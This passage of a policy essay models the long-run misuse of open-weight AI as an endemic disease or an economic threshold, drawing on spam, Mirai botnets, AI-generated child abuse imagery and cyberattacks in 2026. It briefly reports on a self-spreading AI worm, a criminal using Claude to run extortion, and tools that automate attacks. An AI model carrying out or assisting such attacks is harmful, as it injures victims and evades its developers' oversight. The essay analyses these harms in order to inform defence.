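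The disease model applies almost literally to a worm like this, because the infected machine also holds the weights and spreads them. The release of the weights also matters directly. A company could cut off a worm that depended on its hosted model by closing an account, but Guan and colleagues' worm doesn't need one.

### An economic threshold for direct attacks

Direct attacks have to be modeled differently, because the number of past victims doesn't directly affect the number of new ones. That number depends on whether attacking is profitable. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from the condition that criminals who are after money must gain more on average than they spend, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones. This condition implies a form of herd protection.

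Let G be the expected gain from attacking an undefended target and C the cost of an attempt. The attack return ratio is R = G/C. This R is unrelated to the recovered group in the SIR model. Suppose a share q of targets has a defence that always works, and the attacker cannot tell which ones.

1. A random attempt reaches an undefended target with probability 1 − q, so its expected gain is (1 − q)G.
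2. The attempt pays only if (1 − q)G is greater than C, or in other words if (1 − q)R > 1.
3. Attacks therefore stop paying once q reaches 1 − 1/R.

This is the formula for the herd immunity threshold, with R0 replaced by R, the number of attempts that one success pays for. A criminal business shrinks when too few attempts lead to a payment, just as an epidemic shrinks when too few contacts lead to a new case. In both cases, protecting some people also helps those who are unprotected.

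If an attempt costs $100 and an undefended target yields $400, R is 4, and attacks stop paying when 75% of targets have defences. If AI cuts the cost to $10, R is 40 and the threshold rises to 97.5%. In a country with a million small firms, the number that could safely go without a defence would fall from 250,000 to 25,000. The last firms to install defences are probably those with the least money and expertise, so protecting them may cost more per firm than protecting the first 75% did.

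A tenfold fall in the whole cost is a strong assumption, because breaking in is only part of the work. Herley argues that turning access into money is usually the harder part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Suppose that breaking in accounts for $40 of the $100 cost and everything else for $60, and that AI makes only the break-in ten times cheaper. The total falls to $64, R rises to 6.25, and the threshold rises to 84%, well below the 97.5% it would reach if the whole cost fell tenfold.

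AI can also reduce the work needed for the other stages. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay from October 2025, describes a criminal who used Claude to break into networks, decide which data to steal, set the ransom and write the demands. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic could stop that operation. The essay also mentions Villager, a Chinese tool that automates whole attacks with a DeepSeek model. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, which raises q.

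If an attempt cost nothing, R would be infinite and every target would need a defence. Guan and colleagues say their worm has reached this point, since each new infection runs on stolen computing power and costs the attacker nothing extra. Herley doubted that the cost of an attack is ever zero. If it were, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. The two positions are compatible because only the infection is free, and the worm's owner still has to get money out of each victim.

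### Evidence from passwords and car theft

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Herley later added that with two billion people online, even two million attackers would have a thousand potential victims each, so most people cannot have a determined attacker of their own. Both explanations are good, but neither measures the threshold.

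The effect of hidden protection is easier to measure in car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter that police can use to find a stolen car, and nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there. Ayres and Levitt (1998) found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that car theft fell sharply in American cities where Lojack was on sale, while other crime hardly changed. After Lojack was introduced, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Most of the benefit went to people who hadn't bought the device, and each additional unit benefited society by fifteen times its cost.

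This supports the idea that hidden defences protect people who don't have them, but it does not fit the threshold formula. Only about 2% of cars had the device, and hardly any thieves would give up just because they went unpaid for one car in fifty. They gave up because stealing a car with Lojack could land them in jail or lead the police to the workshop where their buyers took stolen cars apart.

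The formula can include that risk. If an attempt on a defended target costs the attacker an extra loss L, attacks stop paying at

q = (R − 1)/(R + L/C)

With a loss worth 20 attempts, the threshold falls from 75% to 12.5% when R is 4, and from 97.5% to 65% when R is 40. For 2% coverage to be enough when R is 4, the loss would have to be worth almost 150 attempts, which is plausible for a jail sentence. A hacker who fails to get into a server in another country usually loses only the attempt, so the higher thresholds are realistic for most online crime. Police work that made failed attacks dangerous would lower them. Herley suggests a cheaper method, setting up fake bank accounts for attackers to waste their effort on.

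### Where the threshold fails

The formula assumes that attackers choose targets at random, but when they can see which targets are protected, they go elsewhere. In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack in some models in some states and advertised it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of those cars fell by about 55%, but that thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states rose enough to offset most of that drop. The increase was greatest for the same models sold there without Lojack. If large banks have visibly good defences, criminals may likewise turn to small hospitals or to banks in poorer countries. The relevant share is therefore the proportion of defended targets among all those an attacker can reach, which for online crime can mean most of the world.

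Some attackers research each target first, which is hard when good targets are rare. Herley gives the example of an attack that works on one person in 10,000 and has to succeed once in 20 attempts to be profitable. The attacker needs some visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. Few signs are that reliable, which is why Herley concluded in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that most users never see most attacks. These attackers concentrate on the few people who are conspicuously rich or famous. AI could let them target more people by making the research easier. When an AI agent checks millions of servers for outdated software, the outdated software is the sign it needs, and the servers that pass the check do not protect one that fails.

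The formula also doesn't cover people who aren't trying to make money, and Herley explicitly leaves them out. A government that wants to shut down another country's power grid will accept a loss on every attempt, as will a man who makes fake sexual images of a former girlfriend or a group trying to make a biological weapon. Defending 97.5% of other targets does not protect the one they have chosen. The only defences that matter against these attackers are the target's own and those that make the act harder to carry out, such as controls on the sale of synthetic DNA. These attackers may also do the worst damage, so a forecast of long-run misuse that covers only crime for profit could leave out most of the harm.

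### Who gets hurt and who pays for protection

AI misuse differs most from disease in that the person who holds the weights is not the person who gets hurt. In an epidemic, harm tends to slow the spread because sick people stay in bed, frightened people keep their distance, and each infection leaves one fewer person susceptible. Someone who attacks others with an open-weight model loses nothing by having it and still has it after harming them.

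The number of people who have a dangerous model is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm, because one criminal can attack a million people and many hobbyists may attack nobody. A restriction that halved that number might reduce the harm by much more than half if it kept the model from the most harmful users, or by almost nothing if the remaining criminals could reach the same victims.

Victims do not become immune, either. A company that restores its servers from a backup without fixing the flaw can suffer the same attack the next day. In the IBM models, too, a cleaned machine was as vulnerable as before. Someone has to find the flaw, write a patch and install it, and each step takes money or time.

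Fear can prompt people to pay for protection. Early in 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe the data from hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. People queued around the block for antivirus software. The disaster didn't happen, because Michelangelo was never common. But the software found many other viruses, including one called Stoned, which turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports of viruses then dropped for a few months and rose again. White and colleagues thought the expense was out of all proportion to the risk, though the software did clean up a lot of machines.

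The Great Barrington argument for reaching immunity sooner by letting infections happen does not apply to AI misuse, because an extra wave of attacks leaves the victims as exposed as before unless somebody learns from it and acts. But a software patch, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy, so a single well-studied attack can lead to protection for millions of machines that never faced it.

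Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, points out that hundreds of millions of small connected devices are hard to update and will run flawed software more or less forever. Madhavapeddy proposes breaking into them with benign attacks that close the flaw, a sort of vaccination without consent. This may be illegal. One maintainer of a widely used program wanted to patch millions of vulnerable devices remotely, and could have, but a lawyer advised against it. Madhavapeddy also proposes having AI generate many slightly different versions of the same program, so that an attack on one is harder to reuse on the rest. In the economic model, this raises C and lowers R.

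The immune system is now a popular image in policy too. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) calls for the United States to build a "digital immune system" out of AI models that detect and block attacks. Unlike the body, which makes its own antibodies, this system would need government research money, independent testing, and help for the small utilities, schools and local governments that could not set it up themselves.

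## Long-run misuse that has been measured: spam, botnets and fake sexual images

Capable open-weight models are too new for us to know whether misuse settles at a lasting level, or how much harm that level does. The argument for counting long-run misuse assumes answers to both questions in its second and third premises, and older capabilities can give some evidence on them. People have misused three of these ever since each became available: bulk email, which anyone with an internet connection has been able to send since the 1990s; the code for Mirai, a program that takes over household devices, public since 2016; and image generators that run on a home computer, public since 2022.

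### Three kinds of cost

In 2012 the UK Ministry of Defence wanted a sober estimate of what online crime costs, because sceptics suspected earlier studies of hyping the problem. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, answered by dividing the cost into three parts:

- Direct loss is the damage to victims, such as the money a thief takes from a bank account.
- Indirect loss falls on society more widely. Someone who stops banking online after hearing about the theft, and drives to a branch instead, bears a cost although nobody stole from her.
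- Defence spending pays for prevention, such as spam filters, antivirus software and the bank's fraud team.

The costs vary widely by type. Clayton (2020), one of the paper's authors, put the yearly cost per person at about ten cents for crimes that exist only because of the internet, tens of dollars for older frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, and about $100 for defence. The team repeated the work in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found that the overall pattern had hardly changed, although phones had overtaken PCs and many services had moved to the cloud (*The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, Light Blue Touchpaper).

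In a country of ten million people, those figures would mean $1 million a year in direct losses from the new crimes and $1 billion a year in security spending. The losses alone would make the problem look almost solved. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same spending also limits larger frauds. But the spending has to continue even after a year with few crimes, because it is one reason there were so few.

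Defence spending also depends only weakly on the number of attacks. A company pays about the same for a spam filter whether it blocks five hundred messages a day or a thousand. Halving misuse may therefore save much less than half of its long-run cost, and a new model may add little to defence spending unless defenders have to buy something they didn't already need.

### Spam

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide.

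Most of the $20 billion is the value of people's time. Rao and Reiley assumed that a person spends five seconds on each spam message that gets past the filter and that an hour of that time is worth $25, which makes about 3.5 cents a message. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) puts the lost time at $14 billion a year, which implies about 1.1 billion such messages a day. The other $6.5 billion is a rough guess at the cost of technology. The article suggests that one second is more realistic than five, which would cut the overall total to about $9 billion and the ratio to less than 50 to one.

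The revenue estimate relies on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. One group took control of infected computers and altered 345 million of the drug advertisements those computers were sending. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports that blacklists stopped three quarters of these messages and that the other 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, about one for every three million messages. Sending spam costs so little that it can be profitable even at that rate, so a filter would have to stop far more than 75% of messages to make it unprofitable.

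Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion a year. They did not mean this literally, because people would give up email first. Digitopoly describes the actual cost as the price of an email system in which strangers can write to each other. That view is reasonable, but the cost recurs every year.

The best long series on the trend since then comes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which publishes monthly counts from nine telecom companies. The last column of the table shows spam per account, because the number of accounts in the survey fell by nearly a fifth in October 2025.

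| Month | Spam messages per day | Share of all email | Spam per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 954 million | 72% | 11.2 |
| August 2011 | 1.59 billion | 72% | 16.6 |
| June 2018 | 419 million | 34% | 3.3 |
| December 2024 | 1.06 billion | 54% | 8.6 |
| March 2026 | 417 million | 40% | 4.2 |

Spam per account fell steeply from its 2011 peak. Since 2016 it has varied between about three and nine messages a day with no lasting trend, so an official who used the mid-2018 figure as the long-run level would have underestimated it. The security company Kaspersky put spam at more than 55% of email worldwide in 2015 (World Economic Forum, *Where does the world's spam come from?*, 2016) and at 45% in 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026).

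Single actions against spammers have had less lasting effect. Rustock, a network of more than a million infected computers, could send 30 billion messages a day until Microsoft and its partners seized the machines controlling it in March 2011. Conversable Economist reports that global spam fell by a third. In the Japanese figures, however, spam passed its February level by April and was 30% above it by August. Spammers also got around email services' requirement that new users type out distorted letters. They hired people to do it, and the advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

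In October 2023 Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. (Phishing messages impersonate someone trustworthy to get passwords or money.) At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still get through. From early 2024 Google also required large senders to prove that their mail came from the address it showed. Gmail users were sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

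AI has so far changed the content of spam more than the amount. By a conservative estimate, language models were writing at least half of all spam by April 2025. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, compared with 3.76 million the year before. The same number of attacks can do more damage if each one is more effective. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails tailored to the recipient by a model drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Kaspersky found 15% more malicious attachments in 2025, although spam's share of email fell from the 47% reported in its *Spam and phishing in 2024*.

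### Mirai and the botnets that followed

A botnet is a network of infected machines that one person controls remotely. The Mirai program built one mostly from home routers, cameras and similar devices, which it took over by trying factory-set passwords their owners had never changed. Its operators used these devices to flood websites with so much traffic that real visitors couldn't get through. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes attacks in September 2016 on the French hosting company OVH, which measured them at more than one terabit per second, then the largest on public record. At the end of that month, Mirai's author published the source code, and other people began building botnets with it.

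*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked infections from August 2016 to February 2017. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, which looked like an endemic equilibrium for a few weeks. Then a new variant exploited a flaw in routers' remote-management software, which gave it a fresh supply of susceptible machines, and infections reached 600,000 at the end of November. Three months later the count had fallen to about 100,000. The study ended at that point, too early to show where the count would settle.

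The attacks have become much larger. In 2025 Aisuru, a botnet whose makers built on the published Mirai code, produced floods of about 30 terabits per second, some thirty times the size of the ones OVH measured. The size of the largest attack is a poor measure of yearly harm, and networks can also carry more traffic than they could in 2016. Still, botnets built on Mirai continued to do harm even though defenders had known exactly how it works for nine years.

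One reason is that the people who could stop the infections don't suffer from them. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of Mirai's infected devices, while its best-known victims were companies and a journalist in France and the United States. An infected camera usually keeps working while it attacks someone else. Restarting it removes Mirai, but the camera is soon reinfected if it still has its factory password. As with Lojack, the precaution mostly benefits other people, so too few owners take it. The targets pay instead, usually by hiring a company that can absorb the flood of traffic.

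### Fake sexual images of children

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to examine child sexual abuse images so it can get them removed, began monitoring AI-made ones in early 2023.

Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Its longer report, *Harm without limits* (2026), shows that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes those videos, still images fell by about a third, and much of the change was a shift from images to video. The foundation's first AI report, in October 2023, covered a month of posts on one dark-web forum, so its counts are not comparable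 with these.

AI-made material still appears in only a small share of the foundation's confirmed reports. The foundation received 491 reports containing it in 2025, up from 193 the year before, according to *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is about one in 600 of the 311,610 confirmed reports in its *Annual Report 2025*. For video, the share is already about 5%. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

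Early figures for 2026 are also up. Children in the UK can ask the foundation to help remove sexual images of themselves. In the first half of the year, 420 of these requests concerned images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

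All these counts are rough guides to the harm. Analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened, so they may miss more fakes as the generators improve. The counts may also overstate the harm, because one person may make a large set of images of the same child, as the foundation notes in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The level of harm is very probably rising, but these figures are too rough to measure how fast.

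The foundation calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own computer with no moderation. Some dark-web forums even ban members who try to use hosted services, because the company could identify them. This evidence comes from what analysts see on the forums, and it does not break down the images by the kind of model that made them. It also describes committed offenders better than schoolchildren. South Korea had a wave of fake sexual images at more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Teenagers often use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. The authorities can shut down an app, but its operator may be running an open model and can start another app.

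A girl whose classmate has faked a nude picture of her is no safer from the next one, and the first may go on circulating. Offenders have trained freely downloadable models on photographs of a woman the foundation calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and whose abuse ended when she was eight. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, conducted before such models existed, two thirds of survivors named the endless circulation of their images as a central source of trauma, and 30% said that someone who had seen the images had recognised them.

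This makes the harm harder to fit into an endemic model, where an infection ends and stops adding to the total. The harm in any year depends partly on every image still in circulation from earlier years, so it could keep rising even if offenders made the same number of new images every year. An estimate of money lost would also include little of that harm.

Protection has to come from others, such as platforms and governments. The foundation added 317,101 digital fingerprints of images and videos to its list in 2025. Platforms can use such a list to block known files, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on it until somebody finds the image. South Korea has made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes. In March 2026, Britain was close to passing a law against possessing or supplying a model made to generate abuse images, and against adapting a model for that purpose. In the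 United States, no federal law explicitly bans such generators, and a district court has found that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made images, though not their production. Such laws can deter people and give police a reason to act, but they do not remove the models from computers that already have them.

### What the cases can show about frontier models

The three cases support the second premise, but they are a biased sample, because people keep records of the misuse that lasts. Most early computer viruses, for instance, never spread widely or died out. Some misuse of open-weight models will probably fade too, so the premise is easier to defend as a claim about particular kinds of misuse than about misuse in general.

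Spam is the most encouraging case, but controlling it depended on an unusual arrangement. A few companies handle much of the world's email, lose customers if inboxes fill with spam, and can protect hundreds of millions of people by improving one filter. A large bank facing AI-assisted hackers is in a similar position. A small water company that can't afford a security team is more like the owner of an infected camera, except that the company will also suffer from the attack. Anyone forecasting the long-run level of misuse should therefore ask who would have to act against each kind, and whether they have the money and a reason to do it.

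Frontier models also change faster than anything in these cases. Someone had to rewrite Mirai before it could infect a new type of device. A general-purpose model can help with that rewriting, and a more capable open-weight model appears every few months. Defenders can use the same models to find weak passwords and write better filters, so we can't tell from past trends whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

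Nobody can observe what would have happened in these cases without publication. We don't know how the years after 2016 would have gone if Mirai's author had kept the code private, or the years after 2022 if nobody had published an image generator. The records therefore cannot show how much of the harm came from publication and how much would have happened anyway, which is what the fourth premise is about.

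These measurements are also of little use for estimating the risk of rare disasters, such as an attack with an engineered virus. Spam and botnets do harm every day, so a few years of counts give a usable estimate of their level. But if an attack has a 2% chance each year, a ten-year record would contain no such attack about four times out of five.

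## Whether AI misuse settles at a steady level

Putting a yearly cost on misuse only makes sense if misuse stays near some level, or returns to one after a disturbance. Spam and botnets have lasted for years, but a harm can last while its level keeps changing. AI misuse might not settle because new models may keep undoing old defences, attackers learn, society reacts to attacks, and the worst attacks may be too rare to have a yearly level.

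### New models against old defences

A new strain of a virus can infect people who were immune to the last one, as Omicron did. A new AI model can likewise get past defences that held against earlier models, for instance by finding flaws those models missed.

Suppose that undefended targets gain protection at a yearly rate d, and that defended ones lose it at a yearly rate w. If q is the defended share, then

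dq/dt = d(1 − q) − wq

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at

q = d/(d + w)

If an undefended firm waits eight months on average for a defence and a defence lasts two years, d is 1.5 a year and w is 0.5 a year. The defended share then settles at 75%, so a steady level is possible even if every defence eventually fails.

That level may still be too low to discourage anyone. Random attacks for profit stop paying once q reaches 1 − 1/R, where R is the attack return ratio. Putting d/(d + w) in place of q and rearranging gives the condition

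d/w ≥ R − 1

When R is 4, defenders have to restore protection three times as fast as new attacks remove it, and when R is 40, thirty-nine times as fast. If a defence lasts two years, undefended firms would need a new one within eight months on average when R is 4 and within 19 days when R is 40. If better models cut the life of a defence to six months, those times would fall to two months and less than five days. *Don't swing at everything* (2026), by Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, reports that companies typically take 30 to 90 days to install patches.

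Some targets never get a defence. In 2025, 32% of the flaws attackers used most were more than ten years old (Help Net Security, *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*). At an R of 40, the threshold is 97.5%, so random attacks remain worthwhile if more than 2.5% of targets run software that nobody will ever update, however quickly the rest are updated.

New models also arrive at intervals, so protection would fall suddenly with each release. Suppose a new open-weight model breaks a quarter of existing defences every six months, and undefended firms again take eight months on average to recover. The defended share would drop to 61% at each release and climb back to 82% before the next. With an R of 4, attacks would be profitable during about the first three and a half months of each cycle. Misuse would rise and fall with each cycle, but its average over several years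 would be stable. If each model broke a larger share of defences than the last, the average would keep rising.

In 2026 defenders faced something like the start of such a wave. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of software flaws disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one monthly update. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model from Anthropic. Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the number of patches had peaked, while a security executive at Anthropic expected the worst to come within months.

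A large number of flaws does not necessarily lead to a large number of attacks, however. Cisco Talos found that 95% of about 3,700 flaws with the highest severity scores had less than a 5% chance of being exploited, according to a standard forecast. The loss rate w depends on the few flaws that attackers use.

### Defences that last

Some defences remain useful as models improve. The programming language Rust prevents a common type of error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, so even a better model would have no such error to find. If 5% of the remaining vulnerable programs moved to such a language each year, half would be safe from that type of error after about fourteen years. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders, and an attacker who needs the physical DNA still has to get past those checks, however good the model's advice. A model might help disguise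 an order, though, so the checks would need updating.

Durable defences take time and cover only part of the problem. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Firefox still contains decades of older code that the company cannot halt all other work to rewrite, and that the programming language Rust prevents only certain types of flaw.

Defenders can also use AI to find the flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a contest in which both sides search the same software for flaws. If the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold this many that the defender has missed:

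A × (N − D)/N

Suppose an attacker and a defender independently search a program with 100 flaws, and each finds the same number. If each finds 10, the attacker has, on average, 9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all of them. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders benefit sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

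Mozilla's experience fits the later stage. An early version of Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in a single release, and Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite". Firefox is a favourable case because it has a skilled security team and can update itself on users' machines.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. Neither is true of most software. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) describes AI-written programs as generally full of flaws and notes that many older devices have nobody to update them. Mozilla warns that AI could make software too complex for people to understand. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

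More effort on both sides doesn't always end up helping the defender. In the same paper, doubling both the missiles fired at a ship and the missiles defending it doubles the expected number of hits, because each interceptor has some chance of missing. Phishing seems closer to this case. No software patch can keep every employee from being fooled, and a filter that stops 99.9% of phishing messages lets through twice as many when attackers send twice as many.

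### Attackers who learn

Viruses change by random mutation, and the changes that help them spread become common. The measles vaccine has worked since the 1960s because no mutation has let the virus escape it. Criminals don't have to rely on chance, because they can study a defence before attacking it.

A security patch, for example, shows which lines of a program changed, and so where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, November 2026) reports on a system built to analyse patches and write attacks from them. With such a system, each patch protects the firms that install it but makes the others cheaper to attack. In the economic model, R rises for the firms that are slowest to update.

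Attackers can also hold back. Schneier on Security predicts that they will use rare flaws either sparingly, to avoid detection, or very widely before anyone can patch them. A year with few attacks may therefore mean either that attackers are weak or that they are saving their best methods, whereas a low count of measles cases means that there is little measles.

When one method stops working, attackers can switch to another. Schneier on Security predicts that as software gets harder to break, they will turn to stolen passwords and to deceiving people with faked voices and video. The amount of any one kind of attack may therefore vary much more than the total. A forecast based only on software flaws would then show misuse falling, even if people were being harmed about as much as before.

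Defenders learn too. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives the example of presidential assassinations. A nineteenth-century assassin had to get close, while a modern rifle is accurate from half a kilometre away. Bodyguards changed their methods as well, so a forecast based only on the rifle would have predicted far too many assassinations. The example is a good reply to forecasts that hold defence constant, but protecting a president against rifles takes more people and planning than protecting one against pistols. Attacks can stay level while spending on prevention rises, and the long-run cost of misuse includes that spending.

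A graph of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, and some people find this reassuring. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* calls the lack of a trend interesting but objects that such deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Countries may avoid a war because both sides could destroy each other, whereas a fraudster working from abroad has much less to fear from his victims.

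### People take precautions when risk rises

In standard disease models, people behave the same way however many of their neighbours are ill. *Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1996) instead models people as weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk of infection. Each person takes precautions only once the infected share of the population passes a personal threshold. As the disease spreads, more people therefore take precautions, which limits its growth. But as the disease becomes rare, people stop taking them, which makes it very hard to eliminate by voluntary means.

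*Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) supports this with data on HIV among men in San Francisco between 1983 and 1992. As the share of men infected rose, an uninfected man's chance of catching the virus in the next six months generally fell. Men taking more precautions as the virus spread would explain this, but the men who took the most risks may also have caught it first, leaving a more cautious group uninfected.

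McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, calls the result "epidemic limbo". The disease stays just serious enough that some people, but not everyone, take precautions. The level of disease depends on how burdensome precautions are and how much people fear infection.

The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose a million identical firms can each buy a fully effective defence for $1,000 a year, and a successful attack costs an undefended firm $50,000. The defence is worth buying when the yearly risk of a successful attack is above 2%. If the risk is higher, more firms buy the defence and some attackers give up. If it is lower, some firms let their defences lapse. The risk to an undefended firm therefore stays near 2%.

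At that risk, an undefended firm loses $1,000 a year on average, which is also what a defended firm spends. Misuse therefore costs the country $1 billion a year in losses and defence spending, whether half the firms have the defence or nine tenths do. Attackers succeed against 10,000 firms a year in the first case and 2,000 in the second, so counting successful attacks would show a fivefold improvement even though the total cost is the same. Philipson makes this point about disease by comparing it to a tax. People who go to great trouble to avoid a tax suffer a loss that never appears in the government's receipts.

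Late reactions produce waves. *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) models people who respond to the number of COVID-19 deaths. Suppose R0 is 3 and a city of ten million people cuts transmission by half when deaths reach 50 a day. In the simplest version of the model, deaths level off at about 100 a day, long before the city reaches herd immunity. When deaths follow infections by several weeks, people react to outdated information, and deaths swing above and below that level. A company that discovers a break-in months later is also reacting to outdated information.

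People also get tired of precautions. In most of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began moving around more before deaths peaked. Fraud could settle at a higher level if the public gets used to it.

This feedback works only when the people at risk can protect themselves. With fake sexual images, schools, platforms, police or lawmakers have to react instead.

### Would governments step in?

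Scott Alexander would wait for a first disaster to prompt governments to act, which relies on lawmakers reacting in time. He argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that AI will make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He predicts that governments would then panic and ban open-weight models. He sees no plausible future in which terrorists wipe out whole towns every week while the government does nothing.

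In Geoffard and Philipson's model, people take fewer precautions as the danger falls, so the harm continues at a level they tolerate. Alexander instead expects a single large response that ends the danger. If he is right, very high misuse would be brief, and there would be no reason to count it as a permanent harm.

He is probably right that no government would tolerate weekly massacres. But a ban would not remove models that people had already downloaded. It could stop developers from publishing more capable ones if enough countries joined, and governments could also control laboratory supplies or pay for better defences. By itself, the ban would cap the danger near the level that provoked it, which would be fairly safe if the provocation were an anthrax attack that killed two people, but not if it were an attack that killed thousands.

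The argument works only if a small warning comes first. The strongest objection, which Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attempted attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. The chance of at least one attempt in that interval is 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the average number of attempts a year and T is the length of the interval in years.

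| Attempts per year | Years between twofold and thousandfold improvement | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 1 | 39% |
| One every two years | 4 | 86% |
| Two | 1 | 86% |

These inputs are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common as well as deadlier, which would move the world from the first row to the third. Even then, an attempt is a warning only if investigators notice it and learn that an open-weight model helped. At least half of the non-state incidents on the list he cites killed no one, so many attempts might not alarm anyone.

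His other answer is that hacking alone will get governments' attention. That would help only if they responded by restricting models that are dangerous in biology. They might just as easily respond with security rules for banks and hospitals, which would do nothing about a virus. People also get used to harms like hacking when they grow gradually. The prospect of a government reaction is a good reason to doubt forecasts of extreme misuse year after year, but it gives us little reason to expect that the first extreme attack will not happen.

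### Harm that has no typical year

A type of harm is heavy-tailed when rare, very large events make up much of the total. Suppose attacks that kill 10 people happen once a year, and attacks that kill ten times as many are always five times as rare. Attacks that kill 100 then happen once every five years, attacks that kill 1,000 once every 25 years, and so on, up to attacks that kill 10 million about once every 15,600 years.

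Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 10 deaths a year from the smallest attacks, 20 from the next size, and double again at each size up to 640 from the largest. The long-run average is 1,270 deaths a year, and half of it comes from the largest attack, which has probably never happened. A typical 30-year record would include only the three smallest sizes and show about 70 deaths a year, one eighteenth of the true average.

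The median is even less informative. Alexander's median is zero deaths, and it would still be zero if one attack on the list had killed a million people. It does describe the usual bioterrorist well, and he is right to find it encouraging about ordinary attempts.

A correct average can also be misleading. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people averages 10,000 deaths a year, but almost every year would have none, and people would be tempted to conclude that the danger had passed. One such attack might also change laws, medicine and travel so much that the old odds no longer applied. An endemic disease, by contrast, kills people every year, so officials can check their estimate and correct it.

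The average can still help an official decide whether to spend money on prevention. The official can multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a forecast of next year. The estimate of that chance has to come from expert judgement and tests of what models can do, because there is no record of such catastrophes to count.

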